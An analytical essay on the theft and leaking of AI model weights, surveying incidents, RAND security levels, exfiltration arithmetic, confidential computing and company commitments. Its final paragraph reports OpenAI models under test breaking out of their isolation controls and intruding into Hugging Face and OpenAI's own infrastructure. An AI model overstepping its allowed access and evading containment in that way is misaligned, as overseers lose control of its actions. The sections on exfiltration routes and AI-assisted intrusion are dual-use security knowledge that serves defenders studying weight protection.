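Everyone owns a screen that can play a pirated film, but few people own the ten or more large chips needed to run a 2-terabyte model. Enforcement against leaked weights can therefore target the computers as well as the copies, though how much that helps depends on who has the file.

| User | Exposure to courts | Access to computers | What enforcement could do |
|---|---|---|---|
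| Hobbyist | Moderate, but hard to find among thousands | Rents chips briefly or runs a reduced version | Discourage most |
| Company with customers | High where courts are independent | Buys or rents what it needs | Stop open use |
| Criminal group | Low | Rents under false names or hijacks accounts | Interrupt and add costs |
| Foreign state | Almost none | Has its own data centres | Very little |

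A determined hobbyist could afford to rent ten chips, which would cost $40 an hour at an assumed $4 per chip. But the hobbyist would have to upload the stolen file to a cloud company that has their payment details and can close their account. Running the model at home avoids this. Rounding each weight to half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, which a few very well-equipped desktop computers can hold between them, though the model then runs slowly and loses some quality.

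Most hobbyists would probably prefer a website that runs the model for them. Such a site would resemble Megaupload more than the Pirate Bay, because it would depend on expensive machines in a particular place. If police seized those machines, all its users would lose access at once. Another operator with a copy of the weights could launch a replacement, as happened with kinoX.to, but kinoX.to needed only links, whereas replacing a popular AI service might take hundreds of chips.

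A company that sells a product based on stolen weights is the easiest target for enforcement. It has a name, a bank account and staff who might report it, and a court can order it to hand over its records. Its customers would also take a legal risk. But fine-tuning could disguise the model's origin, so the developer might struggle to prove the theft. A company could also use the weights privately, for instance to train its own model on their outputs, which would give outsiders little reason to investigate. If the company's own government approved of the theft, a foreign court's order would affect only its business abroad.

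Criminals have less to fear from a lawsuit, but they still need chips to run the model. They already break into other people's cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and could run a model the same way until the owner noticed the bill. Cloud companies can keep closing these accounts, which makes the model unreliable and expensive to use. But they would first have to recognise the model, and they do not normally inspect what customers run. If they searched for exact copies of the weights file, a small change to the file would defeat the search.

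Better legal alternatives drew film pirates away, but they would not help much with criminals either. Most people who want a capable model can pay the developer for access or download a free model that is a few months behind. Those who still want the stolen weights probably want something the developer refuses to sell, such as a model without safety filters. Anyone who gets enough computing power for a short time could also distill the stolen model into a smaller one with some of the same abilities. The smaller model might run on an ordinary computer and would be as hard to withdraw as a film.

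A foreign state has little reason to worry about any of this. It can run the model in its own data centres, which American police can't seize. Export controls may limit how many advanced chips a country has, but running one copy of a model takes very few. Courts can rarely punish a state's hackers either. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets from companies, and none of them has stood trial. And if the state kept its theft secret, the developer would not know to seek enforcement.

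## What have AI companies lost so far?

AI companies' losses become publicly known only when someone publishes the files or discloses the break-in. Three complete models are known to have leaked, none of them the most capable of its time. In the other known cases, outsiders gained access to code, accounts, customer data or, at one hosting company, incomplete models.

| Case | Date | What outsiders got | General route | Time until the loss | Weights included? |
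|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | October 2022 | Source code and picture models | Break-in to the company's repositories | 3 days after launch | Yes |
| OpenAI staff forum | Early 2023 | Internal discussions | Break-in | Unclear | No |
| LLaMA (Meta) | March 2023 | Four language models | Limited release to researchers | 7 days after release | Yes |
| "miqu" (Mistral) | January 2024 | An older language model | Employee of an early customer | 4 months after training | Yes, in rounded form |
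| Mixpanel (supplier to OpenAI) | November 2025 | Data about OpenAI's users | Break-in at the supplier | Unclear | No |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | March 2026 | Source code | Packaging error | 13 months after launch | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Use of the model | A contractor's access | Day of the announcement | No |
| OpenAI's main code repository | July 2026 | Ability to read code | A supplier's flaw and an employee's account | Unclear | Reportedly not |
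| Fireworks AI | October 2026 | Secrets, datasets and models | Misuse of internal credentials | Unclear | Incomplete ones |

### Three models that got out

NovelAI is a small American company that sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures. It launched its picture generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder got into its code repositories, and soon a large collection of its files, including the weights of the picture models, was circulating on BitTorrent. NovelAI confirmed the break-in, though its announcement mentioned only software and source code. Users tested the leaked weights by generating a picture with the same settings on the company's website and on their own computers. Hobbyists then blended the weights into their own models and shared those too, which made the leak even harder to reverse.

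Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It described them in a paper but sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone posted a link to all four models on 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who was presumably an approved researcher or knew one. Meta's takedown requests removed some of the easiest copies to find, but BitTorrent users kept sharing theirs. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak had deprived Meta of control over LLaMA for the four and a half months before it released this better model, although the leak may have influenced the decision to release it.

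In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, then Mistral's best model, which it offered only over the internet. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an older model. Mistral had finished the main part of the leaked model's training on 27 September 2023, four months before the leak. The customer had only a compressed copy, with each weight rounded to a few bits, so the original file never got out. The rounding reduced the model's quality somewhat, but people used it anyway. Mensch did not demand its removal and jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

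Outsiders already knew the architecture of all three models. NovelAI had adapted the open image model Stable Diffusion, Meta had described LLaMA in a paper, and Mistral had built on Llama 2. Users could run the files almost at once, so these leaks are weak evidence of how long an unfamiliar architecture would delay a thief. The files were also fairly small. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA takes up about 130 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in 17 minutes. A 2-terabyte model would take four and a half hours.

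### The finding of no confirmed theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and miqu leaks fit this finding if theft means taking a file without permission, because someone with permission to hold the weights apparently passed them on. The NovelAI leak is harder to reconcile with it, since an intruder took the weights. However, the company never explicitly confirmed that part of the loss, and the report covers general-purpose AI, not specialised picture generators. It is safer to say only that no developer of a leading model has confirmed such a theft.

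As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone stole the complete weights of a frontier model. The closest case, at the hosting company Fireworks AI, involved incomplete models belonging to its customers.

AI companies had other break-ins before 2026. Bengio and colleagues mention one that reached Microsoft's email systems. In early 2023 an intruder got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI told its staff that April but made no public announcement, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government and had taken no customer information. The public found out from the press in July 2024. The case shows that a leading developer may know about a break-in for more than a year before outsiders do.

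OpenAI was much quicker to announce the breach at Mixpanel, a company that collected data on how developers used OpenAI's services. Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 November 2025 and gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI published a notice the next day. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) later clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users. The first version had not mentioned these users, but OpenAI had notified them along with everyone else.

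### Code and access at Anthropic

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on a server. In March 2026 Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of the program's source code through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage. The code revealed some of the company's plans as well as its technology, but it contained no weights. Claude Code is also more like a game than like weights on a server, because customers install it and already had a harder-to-read version of the code.

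Claude Mythos Preview was a more sensitive product. Anthropic considered the model so good at finding security flaws that in early April 2026 it offered access only to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences first. A handful of people in a private online forum started using the model on the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

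Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group had accessed Mythos through a vendor's systems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group had by then used Mythos regularly for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and had supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

The group could send questions to Mythos and read the answers, as a customer could, but it never had the model's weights, even though some headlines called this a leak of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises a later Anthropic report on what is probably the same incident. Outsiders had access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could use Mythos Preview, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biological questions. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning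 about it and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

Outsiders gained access to LLaMA after a week and to Mythos in less than a day, even though Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a few dozen companies. Meta could never get the copies of LLaMA back. Because Anthropic had kept the Mythos weights to itself, it could cut off the intruders the day it learned of them, leaving the forum members with only the answers they had saved.

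### Three researchers in OpenAI's code

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security company, got into OpenAI's main code repository while taking part in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report weaknesses. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库*, they used Anthropic's Claude models to exploit a flaw at the company that hosted OpenAI's public discussion forum, which eventually gave them access to an employee's account. Their first attempt failed, but Anthropic released a newer model that evening, and the next day it found a way in.

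The repository reportedly held OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, including methods that make its models faster and more efficient. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said it held no weights, which is plausible because code repositories are poorly suited to storing files of many gigabytes. OpenAI said its review had found only "limited" reading of code changes and of information about its private repositories. The researchers stopped when they realised they might be looking at sensitive material. To prove they had gained access, they proposed adding their team's name to a document, but OpenAI did not accept the proposal.

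OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the team's report and paid them $6,500, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). A competitor might have paid far more for the same access. Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, described the team as three ordinary people with AI subscriptions. That somewhat understates their expertise, since they are professional security researchers and one of their tools was a special version of Claude open only to qualified people in their field. Still, the team was tiny compared with a state's hacking unit, and it needed only about two days to gain access.

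Earlier that month, OpenAI models under test had broken into Hugging Face and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). After the two incidents, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. In September it also disclosed security incidents that it had not previously made public, none of which is known to have involved stolen weights. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that an audit had found several serious problems, which the company had fixed.

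The Hacktron case does not show that the team could have taken the weights. An employee's account may give access to the code but not to the storage that holds the weights. But an intruder can learn from the code how the company's systems fit together, and it contains methods that a rival could use in its own models for years. If a thief already had the weights, the code would also remove most of the difficulty of running them.

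### Incomplete models at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, including the coding company Cursor and the software company Notion. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It began notifying customers the next day. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the first notice said there was no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, Fireworks corrected this, saying that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The secrets were digital keys that open other systems, and the incomplete models included weights, according to 林.

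Fireworks has not explained what "incomplete" means. The files could be parts of finished models, which would be close to worthless, or versions saved during training, which may work quite well. Many companies use hosting services to adapt open models to their own needs, so some of the weights were probably modified versions of models that anyone can download. No report suggests that the intruders got a frontier developer's model.

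A second breach followed on 24 October. Intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through one of its cloud providers, which they had attacked the day before, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Claims Journal reports that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Notion heard from Fireworks on 2 November and disconnected its systems, but Fireworks did not warn it until 6 November that the intruders might have reached Notion's own customer data.

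Cursor suffered more. Intruders used a key stolen at Fireworks to get into several of Cursor's internal systems and its customer data, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026). Lazzaroni (2026) reports in *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque* that they also accessed its source code and distributed a malicious version of the Claude Code extension that could have reached up to 5,000 users. The extension installed a backdoor on the user's computer. Programmers at AI companies use tools like these, so a break-in at a hosting company can put them at risk even if they have never shared a file with it.

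Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group after money. Such groups often hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. Greig cites Google researchers who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million for some victims before the access was cut off. For these criminals, a stolen account is in some ways better than stolen weights, because it comes with the chips to run the model and somebody else pays for them. This may be one reason criminals have not published a frontier model.

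Fireworks corrected its first notice five weeks after the discovery, and that delay also affects how much to trust statements in the other cases. The company may have been honest when it reported "no sign of access", since investigators can report only what they have found so far, but the statement was wrong. Symantec was similarly mistaken about its source code for years. Anthropic's finding about Mythos came from a later review, so it is more reliable than a statement made on the first day, but it still depends on Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot check.

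### Partners and intruders

Two of the three complete models leaked through people whom the developer or its customer had trusted with the file. The only intruder known to have taken complete weights took them from NovelAI, a small start-up whose models were a few gigabytes each. Intruders at the largest developers have gained access to messages, code and the use of models, but no one has confirmed that they reached the weights. Nor has anyone confirmed that insiders charged with theft, such as Linwei Ding at Google, took weights.

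Most of the losses involved other companies. Meta's and Mistral's weights leaked from outside recipients, OpenAI's user data leaked from a supplier, and access to Mythos leaked from a vendor's systems. The Hacktron researchers started with the host of OpenAI's forum. Fireworks was a supplier to the companies whose models it exposed. A developer can spend heavily to protect its own network and still depend on dozens of smaller firms to be careful, as Microsoft depended on a partner that leaked part of Windows.

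However, developers have changed how they share their models since 2023. Meta and Mistral sent early users the model files, so a single careless or generous recipient could publish them. The companies that tested Mythos received access over the internet, so none of their thousands of employees could leak the weights the way someone leaked LLaMA. The partners that still hold frontier weights are mainly the cloud companies that run the models, and they are fewer and far better protected than a typical early customer. The leaks of LLaMA and miqu therefore show what can happen when a developer hands out files, but they are a poor guide to the risk for weights it keeps on servers.

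The known cases may also make partners look more dangerous than intruders when the reverse is true. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu wanted others to have them, so the leaks became public. An intruder who stole a frontier developer's weights to gain an advantage would want to keep them from everyone else, so the theft would not appear in the table.

### What silence about states means

No government has publicly admitted to stealing a frontier model, and no developer has publicly accused a government of doing so. This is reassuring only to the extent that the public would be likely to hear of such a theft.

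Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially sees a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen a particular model. If the public would learn of a theft 80 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should reduce that estimate to about 8 per cent. If the public would learn of it only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 28 per cent. But a frontier model that anyone could download would attract attention almost immediately, so hearing nothing is very strong evidence that nobody has published the model.

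For states, the 10 per cent figure is closer to the truth than the 80 per cent one. A spy agency could use stolen weights without showing the model's output to outsiders. A company that sold access to a stolen model would find it harder to hide the theft, because users might recognise the model, as they recognised miqu. The lack of any such product is some evidence against large-scale commercial use of stolen weights, although fine-tuning could disguise a stolen model.

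In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accuse six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, which is different from stealing their weights. This is weak evidence that the six did not have the weights of the models they queried, since a company with the weights could run unlimited queries on its own computers. It doesn't show what weights an intelligence service might have and not share.

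After the Mythos incident, David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got access, China had already breached the model. Lindner offered no evidence for this, though a capable state could plausibly have found the same way in. That would have let it use Mythos until Anthropic closed the route, but would not have given it a copy of the weights.

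There is little reason to think that the companies' defences explain the lack of reported thefts. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report that places both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. That level of security should stop criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. States may have decided that stealing the weights wasn't worth the risk of exposing their sources, or they may have tried and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing.

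Past thefts took a long time to surface, even when the victims were experts. When a Chinese group copied an NSA exploit, it took about six years for the public to find out. Frontier language models have been an obvious target for states since about 2023. If a state stole a model that year and the theft took as long to surface, the public would learn of it around 2029.

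## What stands between a thief and the weights today?

The five-level scale on which OpenAI and Anthropic rank at or just below level 3 comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and reviewed past attacks. It identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a model, in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors against real organisations, and most of the categories have a parallel in the cases described earlier.

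| Category | Vectors | Example | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that nobody has fixed | EternalBlue, the NSA's Windows exploit |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Stealing a password | *Half-Life 2* |
| Undermining access control | 4 | A hidden weakness in the encryption | TETRA's shortened key |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | A badly configured server | Twitch |
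| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation | Six Chinese companies accused of it |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on a connection | The first Xbox's internal wiring |
| Physical access | 7 | Tampering with the hardware | The Xbox One's power supply |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking a supplier | Fireworks AI and Cursor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing staff | Spies such as John Walker |

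Strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of success in each of the nine categories. The chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.95^9, or 37 per cent. Making one category completely safe lowers this only to 34 per cent, while halving the risk in all nine lowers it to 20 per cent. This calculation is crude because real attacks combine several categories, but it supports RAND's advice that companies should generally finish the measures for one security level before spending heavily on the next.

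### Five grades of attacker

RAND also divides attacks into five grades by the skill and resources behind them. Each security level is the protection a company needs against attacks of the matching grade.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic training | Not specified |
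| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use | 4 |
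| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to Top Secret | 8 |

The grades classify operations rather than countries. Grade 4 covers attacks that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and grade 5 covers the handful it cares about most. A government could therefore move up a grade just by making the theft of a particular model a top priority.

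The step from SL3 to SL4 is expensive because RAND stops trusting software at the critical points. A state may know of software flaws that nobody else does, and an intruder might use them to take over any program meant to block a transfer. At SL4 the hardware has to enforce the most important limits, which may mean changing how companies build their data centres. The layers also have to be independent, so that one administrator's password can't open two of them.

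RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's best operations. The levels are therefore informed opinion about what should work. Nobody has compared thefts at companies on different levels to measure how much each level helps.

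### Fewer copies and fewer people

A company uses its weights where it trains the model, where researchers experiment with it, and where it serves staff and customers. Serving customers alone takes many copies. If one copy occupies ten chips, a company that uses 100,000 chips for a single model runs 10,000 copies. It can't run fewer without turning customers away, but it can reduce the number of places that hold a complete file someone could open and copy. RAND treats this reduction as a condition for most other protection, because a company can't guard a copy it has lost track of.

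Reducing the number of people with access helps against outsiders as well as disloyal staff, because intruders often work through an employee's account. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Most work does not require reading the whole file, so part of the solution is to give researchers a program that can run or adjust the model but has no command for copying the weights.

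Programs have accounts too, and AI agents now do much of the work inside these companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. Standing access is ongoing permission rather than permission for one task. Removing it leaves fewer useful accounts for an intruder to steal, but somebody still has to maintain the storage, as Joshua Schulte did for the CIA system he copied.

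### Moving 2 terabytes

A thief who can read the weights still has to get them out. A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second, ordinary in a data centre, can carry in just under 27 minutes. Such a burst would be conspicuous, but an engineer who looked at the alert an hour later would be too late to stop it. A transfer spread over 60 days needs only about 3 megabits per second, which is roughly the rate of one video stream and a tiny addition to the traffic of a company with millions of customers.

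The slow method is risky for the thief, who has to escape notice for two months. If the company has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each day, the transfer has a less than 5 per cent chance of succeeding. If the daily chance is 1 per cent, the transfer succeeds 55 per cent of the time. RAND says that most intrusions by the most capable groups last for years before discovery. If discovery takes 1,000 days on average, the daily chance is 0.1 per cent and the transfer succeeds 94 per cent of the time. A company that specifically watches its weights should notice a theft sooner, though nobody outside the company knows how much sooner.

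People have removed far more than 2 terabytes from other organisations.

| Loss | Reported size | Equivalent in 2-terabyte models | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama Papers, from a law firm (published 2016) | 2.6 terabytes | 1.3 | Journalists who received the files |
| Shanghai police records (2022) | 23 terabytes | About 11 | The anonymous seller |
| CIA hacking tools (2016) | 0.18 to 34 terabytes | Up to 17 | The CIA's internal review |
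| Files at the home of NSA contractor Harold Martin (2016) | 50 terabytes | 25 | Prosecutors |
| Sony Pictures (2014) | 100 terabytes | 50 | The hackers |

The two figures from criminals may be exaggerated. Sony's attackers published only a small part of what they claimed to have, and Martin had been taking material home for about twenty years. But even the Panama Papers, the smallest single collection here with a confirmed size, are larger than the model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI companies, because these victims held huge numbers of ordinary files that staff opened and moved every day. An AI company knows which file it most needs to protect and can treat any unexpected movement of it as an emergency.

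Size also protects a model less than these figures suggest, because an attacker could compress the weights before sending them, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

A strict limit on outgoing data can make the slow method much slower. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a group of servers that sends customers 10 million pages a day needs to send only 30 gigabytes, ignoring technical overheads. If the hardware blocks anything beyond 33 gigabytes a day, a thief who used all the spare capacity would need 667 days to move 2 terabytes, and few models would still be at the frontier by then. The limit works less well for a service that also sends images or video, because its normal traffic is much larger. Some of RAND's experts considered the idea extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would be ineffective and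 would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

Anthropic's computing clusters block all outgoing traffic except connections that someone has approved. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether the answers leaving its servers come from a particular set of weights, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The check is meant to detect tampering, but it could also make it harder to smuggle out data disguised as answers. Neither measure stops someone from walking out with a drive containing the weights. To prevent that, RAND recommends guards, searches and a ban on personal devices near the machines.

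### Encryption while the model runs

Companies can encrypt weights when storing them or sending them over a network, and a thief who copies the encrypted file without the key can't use it. But chips can't run a large model at a practical speed while its weights are encrypted, so an ordinary server decrypts them when it loads the model. Anyone who fully controls that server can then read the weights from its memory.

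Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read, and neither can the cloud company's administrators. To get the key to the weights, the processor has to prove which program is running in that area. It sends the developer's key server a description of the program, signed with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The server releases the key only if the description matches one on its list of approved programs. If an intruder changed the program so that it also saved a copy of the weights, the description would no longer match and the server would withhold the key.

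Confidential computing does not help if the approved program itself has a flaw that leaks the weights. It is also weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys from leading confidential-computing systems. Markus Gaasedelen also had physical access when he broke the Xbox One's security, and he could work at his own pace. A guarded data centre removes most of this advantage, unless the attacker works there or tampered with the server before delivery.

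In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but it was not yet ready for everyday use on this scale. The work was still unfinished two years later. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. The respondents ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module, specialised hardware for guarding weights, eighth. They ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, which suggests that they do not expect technical defences to be enough.

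Recent discoveries raise the possibility that the encryption itself could fail. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. In November Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in an old form of RSA. Companies do not normally use either system to encrypt large files, and nobody had deployed HAWK. But signatures matter for confidential computing, because a forged one could cause a key server to release the decryption key. In December Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that other weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these weaknesses affects stored weights.

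A thief could also keep an encrypted copy of the weights and wait for someone to break the cipher. Spy agencies have good reason to do this with diplomatic messages, which can stay sensitive for decades, but a model that takes five years to decrypt would probably be of little use.

### Cutting the connection

SL5 puts the weights on a network with no link to the outside world, which prevents both the 27-minute transfer and the 60-day one. Attackers then have to get something physically in or out, which has happened before. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached computers that were not on the internet, probably on a USB drive.

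RAND makes an exception for the copies that serve customers, which is a very large exception for an AI company. Isolation is more practical for a model the company is still training or testing. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI introduced these measures to contain its own models, but training offline also removes the easiest way for a thief to get the weights out. Halting a model's output does not prevent anyone from copying its file.

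In May 2026, after initial discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under "extreme security practices" and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had worked mostly on measuring how much productivity the company would lose, and had not focused on the corresponding physical security.

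### What companies have promised and what they have done

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, publicly commits the company to security standards that depend on what a model can do. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that models with dangerous potential for misuse now require "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, so it is meant to stop much the same attackers as SL3. The previous version required level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The framework gives outsiders no way to tell whether Google meets these standards, and the commentary criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited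 external accountability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists controls that include encrypting stored and transmitted weights and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive steps. It also says that the controls follow ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, two common standards that independent auditors use to assess companies. Those audits can show that a company follows its own procedures over time, but the standards cover data handling in general, and thousands of ordinary businesses meet them without being able to keep out an intelligence service.

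Anthropic has published the most detail about completed work. In April 2026 its security team concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", and the company put hardening its systems ahead of other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic says that by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs.

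Anthropic describes its models as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but adds that it can't guarantee a particular level of effectiveness. The attackers this description excludes are the most important ones here. ai.rud.is (2026) points out in a reading of Anthropic's August risk report that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal work by its AI agents.

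Anthropic wants to have complete central records of its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In the same roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens on the earliest date, the company will have its most valuable weights yet several months before its target date for the security improvements.

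In November Anthropic pushed the main training of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, partly to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). More of the defences can therefore be ready by the time there are new weights to steal. The delay doesn't protect the models Anthropic already has, and six weeks is short compared with the seven months left until the July target.

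Outsiders have publicly checked very little of this. Anthropic plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but the review concerns incidents in which Claude models gained access to other people's computers. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They might see weaknesses that a public document would leave out. The Financial Times report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's security levels is the closest thing to a published rating, but it is a newspaper's account. The most convincing test of OpenAI's defences probably came in July, when the three Hacktron researchers got into its code.

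Companies do have a good reason to keep some details private. Anthropic removed parts of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, though its employees and board can read the full version. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers describe their security in general terms to the public and give the details to a government agency on request. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked better methods for auditing AI companies seventh. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells such audits and, as they disclose, could profit from the recommendation. This is a reason to treat the ranking with caution, but an auditor who can inspect a company's systems would still know more about its security than someone who reads its blog.

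### AI in attack and defence

RAND set its grades when a sophisticated attack needed a team of skilled people. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. The models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

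The conditions helped the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real AI company has staff looking for intruders, and taking over its office network would not automatically give an attacker the weights. The result is strong evidence that AI can find a way through a well-built network, but much weaker evidence that it can do so unnoticed and then copy out 2 terabytes.

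The price of an attack may matter more than the skill behind it. RAND estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds, and warns that many attempts add up. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in a hundred independent tries, which at $168 each would cost less than $17,000. Until recently, only a state could have afforded that much expert work. Early failures against a defended network would probably raise an alarm and make later tries harder, but a criminal group could spread its attempts over dozens of companies and suppliers.

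AI can also attack from the inside. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July also got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A model working in a company's systems is already past the outer defences, much as an employee is, so restrictions on automated accounts protect the weights from the company's own AI as well as from thieves.

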